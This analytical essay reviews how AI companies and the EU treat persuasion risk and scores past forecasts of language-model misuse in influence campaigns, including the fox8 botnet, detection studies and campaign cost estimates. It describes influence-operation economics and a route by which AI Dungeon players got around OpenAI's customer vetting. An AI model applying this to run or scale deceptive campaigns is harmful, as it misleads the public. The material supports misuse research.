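Several companies now test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise in advance to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches a set threshold. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Each of the four categories had a scale from low to critical, and OpenAI would not deploy a model that still rated above medium after safeguards.

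OpenAI's persuasion scale had a fixed baseline, which GPT-2's release lacked. A model was rated medium if its writing was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and high if it could change the minds of people with strong opposing beliefs. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium in 2024. If the scale had stayed in force, OpenAI might have had to decide whether models that out-persuade professional canvassers and champion debaters should be rated high.

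OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk by limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and relying on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025). The *Preparedness Framework* sets a deliberately high bar for severity, of roughly thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

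Persuasion meets the criterion of being measurable, since researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of people. It fits the other criteria less well. Covert campaigns have rarely had measurable effects, let alone effects on that scale. Propaganda isn't new, and most of the change in people's opinions after talking to a chatbot fades within months. But an election result lasts, and someone who swung a close election could cause damage that no survey would capture. Dropping the category was defensible under the criteria, but they are so strict that they exclude most of the harm misinformation could plausibly do.

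The replacement measures also work differently. A threshold applies before a model is released, while investigators find misuse only after it has begun.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection is particularly relevant to persuasion because Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, and extra training made several models more persuasive in the British experiments.

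Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026, after a model called Astra came close to the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from that November, describes safeguards for each phase of a model's life: OpenAI isolates models during research, monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them to the public. The stages are now phases in the life of a single model, rather than the successive model sizes of 2019.

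### Manipulation at Google DeepMind and in the EU

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The definition concerns what happens during people's interactions with the model, so it fits poorly with fake articles and batches of comments, which make up most of the campaigns on record.

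The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most capable models for four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation, including attempts to influence large populations through persuasion or deception. A few months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework, it signed the code and so took on a duty to assess that risk. Under the code, each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

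Neither document specifies how many points of opinion change would be too many. The models that beat expert persuaders in 2026 would already exceed a limit set at a professional canvasser's performance, but they would probably fall far below a limit of a ten-point change lasting six months, because most of their effect faded within months.

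## Forecasts of misuse and how they fared

A developer that withholds a model, or stops tracking a risk, relies on a forecast of what people will do with the model. Researchers and companies began making such forecasts about generated text before GPT-2 existed, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

### What forecasters expected

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so their predictions ran to early 2023. They drew on a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and wrote short scenarios for each kind of threat. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper, letting more people attack more targets. Their political scenarios included personalised messages to voters in swing districts and "denial-of-information" attacks, in which bots bury real information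 under noise. They also thought software could write and publish fake news, just as it already produced routine sports reports.

In February 2019, OpenAI listed misleading news, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam as uses it feared, but gave no dates. By November, it expected more misuse if models became more reliable and coherent. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* added that a public interface for generating text could let unskilled people misuse language models, though it was hard to predict when. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it expected malicious actors to become more interested once models were consistent and steerable.

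In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, drawing on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts, were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence campaigns. They expected more propagandists, including firms for hire, as well as larger campaigns, more persuasive messages and less of the repeated wording that gives campaigns away. But they said their projections were "not intended as explicit forecasts". One of their main unknowns was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would reach the public, and ChatGPT had launched less than two months before they published.

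Warnings grew stronger before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum reported that experts it surveyed ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. In March, the security company Recorded Future predicted that language models would make content for influence campaigns 100 times cheaper, according to The Next Web (2024).

### Watching forums for misuse

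OpenAI also looked for signs that its 2019 forecast was coming true. *Release Strategies* sorts possible attackers into three tiers:

- people with little skill or money, who may have a political motive or just be curious
- people with moderate programming skills, who could build something like a spam tool
- skilled and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states

OpenAI tracked the two lower tiers by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It treated public discussion as an early sign of private development. People discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February announcement, but less by mid-May, and they seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI found a few explicit plans, but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. By 2020 it had found no successful malicious deployment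 and had noticed that talk of misuse followed press coverage.

The discussion on the forums therefore partly reflected OpenAI's own publicity. A burst of talk after a company warns of misuse is weak evidence that anyone intends to try it. The silence afterwards does little to show that nobody does, because people building something have little reason to announce it.

State groups don't plan operations on public forums, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2's release. But the analysts could only examine known operations, and a campaign that mixed generated posts with human ones might have looked the same as earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 or similar models, though it didn't say what for.

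The search could reveal little about states, as a simple calculation shows. If OpenAI had started with a 20% estimate that low-skilled people were using GPT-2 in a campaign, and the same estimate for states, the effect of finding nothing would depend on how often its monitoring uncovered such use. If it did so half the time among low-skilled people but only 5% of the time among states, finding nothing should lower the estimate for low-skilled people to 11%, but the estimate for states only to 19%. The method was therefore weakest for states and similar groups, which OpenAI thought were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2.

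### Scoring the predictions

Few of these forecasts included a deadline, and none included a probability, so the table shows whether the predicted events happened and, if they didn't, what was wrong with the forecast.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: automated, personalised disinformation | Early 2023 | Generated text appeared in campaigns at about that time, but individual tailoring remained rare | Timing, slightly; effect, since tailoring adds little persuasion |
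| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: bots bury real information under noise | Early 2023 | No clear case using a language model | Attackers' interest, not capability |
| OpenAI, February 2019: fake news, impersonation, fake posts | None | All three happened, with known cases from 2023 | No date to test |
| *Release Strategies*, November 2019: easy interfaces enable misuse | None | Known cases began within months of ChatGPT's launch | Nothing so far |
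| OpenAI, 2020: more interest once models are steerable | "Eventually" | Known cases followed instruction tuning | No date to test |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023: more propagandists, including firms for hire | None | Firms and lone operators used models | Total number unknown |
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2023: more persuasive messages | None | Better English helped some operators, but most campaigns found few readers | Effect |
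| Recorded Future, 2024: content 100 times cheaper | None | True of generation alone, but not if people check the posts | Capability, because models still needed checking |
| World Economic Forum, 2024: misinformation the most severe risk | Early 2026 | Traditional influences overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections | Effect, though the ranking covered all misinformation |

Some of the evidence on firms for hire comes from OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), which describes five campaigns, including one by a commercial company in Israel. The evidence doesn't show whether new firms entered the business because of language models or existing firms started using them.

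Recorded Future's figure shows how much a forecast can depend on which costs it includes. In the middle of Musser's ranges, a post written by a person costs 36 cents. Generating a short post with GPT-4 cost about a quarter of a cent at 2023 prices, which is roughly 150 times cheaper. But if a person reads each draft, a post costs about 7 cents even when every draft is usable, which is only about five times cheaper.

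### Indistinguishable text and transformed misinformation

OpenAI predicted in November 2019 that people would find generated text increasingly hard to detect. The following year, readers distinguished GPT-3's news articles from human-written ones with 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The forecast has held up well for ordinary readers, although people who use chatbots heavily can still detect generated text much more accurately.

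Some forecasters overstated how hard fake accounts would be to detect, since investigators can examine much more than an account's text. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, warned in its *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2023/1* (2023) that models like GPT-4 made real and fake accounts nearly impossible to tell apart. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes the fox8 botnet, a group of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. The best available text classifiers couldn't separate these accounts from human ones, but they could still be identified by their behaviour, because they used stolen pictures and replied to and retweeted one another in a dense cluster.

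To confirm the forecast that indistinguishable text would transform misinformation, someone would have to show that generated text led people to believe or do things they otherwise wouldn't have. The company reports on known campaigns contain no such evidence, so the forecast remains unproven. The reports mostly rate the campaigns' reach as low, which counts against the forecast but doesn't rule out gradual effects on small groups.

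A larger supply of generated text isn't enough to show harm. For *Machine-Made Media* (2023), Hanley and Durumeric ran a detector on 15.46 million articles from 3,074 news sites. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the share it classified as machine-written rose from 0.39% to 2.22% on misinformation sites and from 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream sites. The starting figures may be largely false alarms, since a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written article in 250 would produce a share of 0.4% even if no articles were machine-written. The increase on misinformation sites is harder to attribute to false alarms, but it brought the share to only about one article in 45. Hanley and Durumeric also didn't measure whether anyone believed those articles.

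### From GPT-2 to the first known campaign

The fox8 botnet is the earliest well-documented case. According to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT*, the researchers who found it searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 for "as an ai language model", a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022, so the botnet must have started using it within the following five months. The botnet mostly promoted cryptocurrency sites, so the table also gives the delay until September 2023, when the Russian-run site DC Weekly began rewriting news with a model.

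| Starting point | Months to fox8, at most | Months to DC Weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2, February 2019 | 50 | 55 |
| Full GPT-2, November 2019 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-3 without a waiting list, November 2021 | 17 | 22 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 | 10 |

The first *known* use therefore came about four years after GPT-2, but earlier uses may have gone unnoticed. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 weren't trained to refuse requests, so a search for ChatGPT's stock refusal would almost never have found a campaign that used them. Specialists can also be slow to notice a case. In *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, written for the security firm Mandiant in August 2023, Cantos, Riddell and Revelli said they hadn't yet observed an influence operation using language models. The paper on fox8 had appeared the month before, though Mandiant may not have counted a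 cryptocurrency botnet as an influence operation. Mandiant did expect rapid adoption, and DC Weekly's switch came five weeks later.

The models' lack of ability can't explain the whole delay. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues describe a study from October 2019, when Idaho asked the public to comment on changes to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A Harvard medical student used GPT-2 to generate comments and submitted them as if ordinary citizens had written them. Volunteers later couldn't tell them from human comments. Within eight months of its announcement, GPT-2 could write short comments that passed as human when nobody checked them closely.

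But GPT-2 was awkward to use. In February 2019, OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good sample and got reasonable ones about half the time on familiar subjects. Larger models were also hard to run. *Disinformation at Scale* (2021), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference, shows the full GPT-2 running out of memory on Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers. According to the slides, no single graphics processor could hold GPT-3. Propagandists who already had writers had little reason to deal with these problems.

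Fake profile pictures are a useful comparison with machine-generated text. Cantos and colleagues found many campaigns using AI-generated faces from 2019 onwards, including some aligned with Russia, China, Iran and seven other countries. They attributed this partly to public tools such as thispersondoesnotexist.com, which supplies a new face on request. One pro-Cuban account even left the site's label in its picture. This suggests that propagandists quickly adopt AI when it is easy to use. But text is harder to use than faces because a post has to make a particular point, whereas almost any face will do.

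ChatGPT made generating text about as easy as getting a face from that website. Hanley and Durumeric compared the trends before and after its launch and found a marked increase in machine-written articles on misinformation sites and small mainstream sites, but no corresponding increase on large mainstream ones. The detector's training data included text from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, which may have made the increase look somewhat larger than it was. Small sites are less likely to employ programmers, so the pattern fits the idea that ease of use was important. ChatGPT was also free and good at following instructions, which makes the causes of the increase difficult to separate. But paying customers had been able to use instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 since early 2022, so better instruction-following alone probably doesn't explain the timing.

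### What scale can predict

Forecasters had better tools for predicting fluency than for predicting misuse. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) drew on earlier work showing that a model's loss, the natural logarithm of its perplexity, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation, data and parameters. If a tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.7, the next tenfold increase should lower it to about 2.43, and perplexity would fall from about 20 to 15 to 11. Fluency is closely related to how well a model predicts text, so someone in 2019 could reasonably expect it to keep improving.

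A model's particular abilities are harder to predict than its loss. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a single day. Researchers dispute how much such jumps depend on how the answers are scored, but either way, a forecaster couldn't have used a smooth curve for loss to predict when addition would become reliable. It could be just as hard to predict when a model will be able to write text that persuades a particular group.

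Users also find abilities that developers didn't plan to offer. The makers of the game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing, but players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. This in effect gave them general access to GPT-3 when OpenAI was approving its customers individually. A forecaster who looked only at the approved uses would have missed this. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what models could do couldn't have worked out from that when the first campaign would happen, because people took years to use abilities that GPT-2 already had.

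### Better indicators than fluency

*Release Strategies* proposed a more useful way to compare models, based on how much time and expertise people need to produce text of a given quality with and without each one. This comes close to measuring uplift directly. A developer could give novices an hour to write posts in a foreign language, with and without the model, and count how many a native speaker would accept. The result would reflect price, reliability and ease of use together, each of which would have led to a different warning on its own.

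Forecasters who looked only at the price of a language model would have expected misuse too early. Anyone could download GPT-2 for free in 2019, years before the first known misinformation campaigns that used machine-generated text. The cost of a usable post is more informative because it includes the wages of the people who check drafts.

Forecasters would also have predicted an early date if they had measured reliability by Musser's break-even point, which GPT-3 had probably passed by 2021. The failure rate at which operators can stop checking posts better indicates how far a campaign can grow, since it determines whether more posts require more staff. It would be less useful for predicting the first use, because early adopters can read everything they publish.

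Ease of use fits the timing best, both for faces in 2019 and for text after ChatGPT. With only two cases, it is always possible to find an indicator that fits in hindsight. But *Release Strategies* and Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues both identified ease of use before the first known campaigns came to light, which makes it more convincing than an explanation devised afterwards.

None of these indicators predicts whether anyone will read the text. ISD's *Hey, fellow humans* describes a ChatGPT campaign aimed at Americans who supported Ukraine, less than a year after the chatbot's launch. The researchers called the campaign technically unsophisticated and found it because the operators had posted one of ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT had helped unskilled operators start a campaign but hadn't given them an audience. Forecasters could better predict effects by counting the followers a campaign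 already has, the outlets that accept its articles and the trusted people it can impersonate. For example, the Iranian operators in OpenAI's October 2026 report had much more success with articles in established outlets than with comments from their own accounts.

### Putting probabilities on misuse

A forecast with a deadline and a probability can be scored, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. Imagine that two people forecast every January from 2019 to 2023 whether anyone would have documented a campaign that used a language model by the end of that year. The answer was no for the first four years and yes for the fifth. Someone who said 70% every year would average 0.41, while someone who said 20% would average 0.16. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better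 than the 70% forecaster's score even though that forecaster was right about the final year.

Predicting serious effects is harder because there are so few cases to learn from. OpenAI has given one campaign a Category 5 rating in about two and a half years, or 0.4 a year. If such cases arise independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is

1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%

With only one case, the 95% interval for that chance runs from about 1% to 89%. Forecasters could test their predictions sooner on more common outcomes, such as the number of campaigns that reach Category 3, if companies keep publishing cases and rating them the same way.
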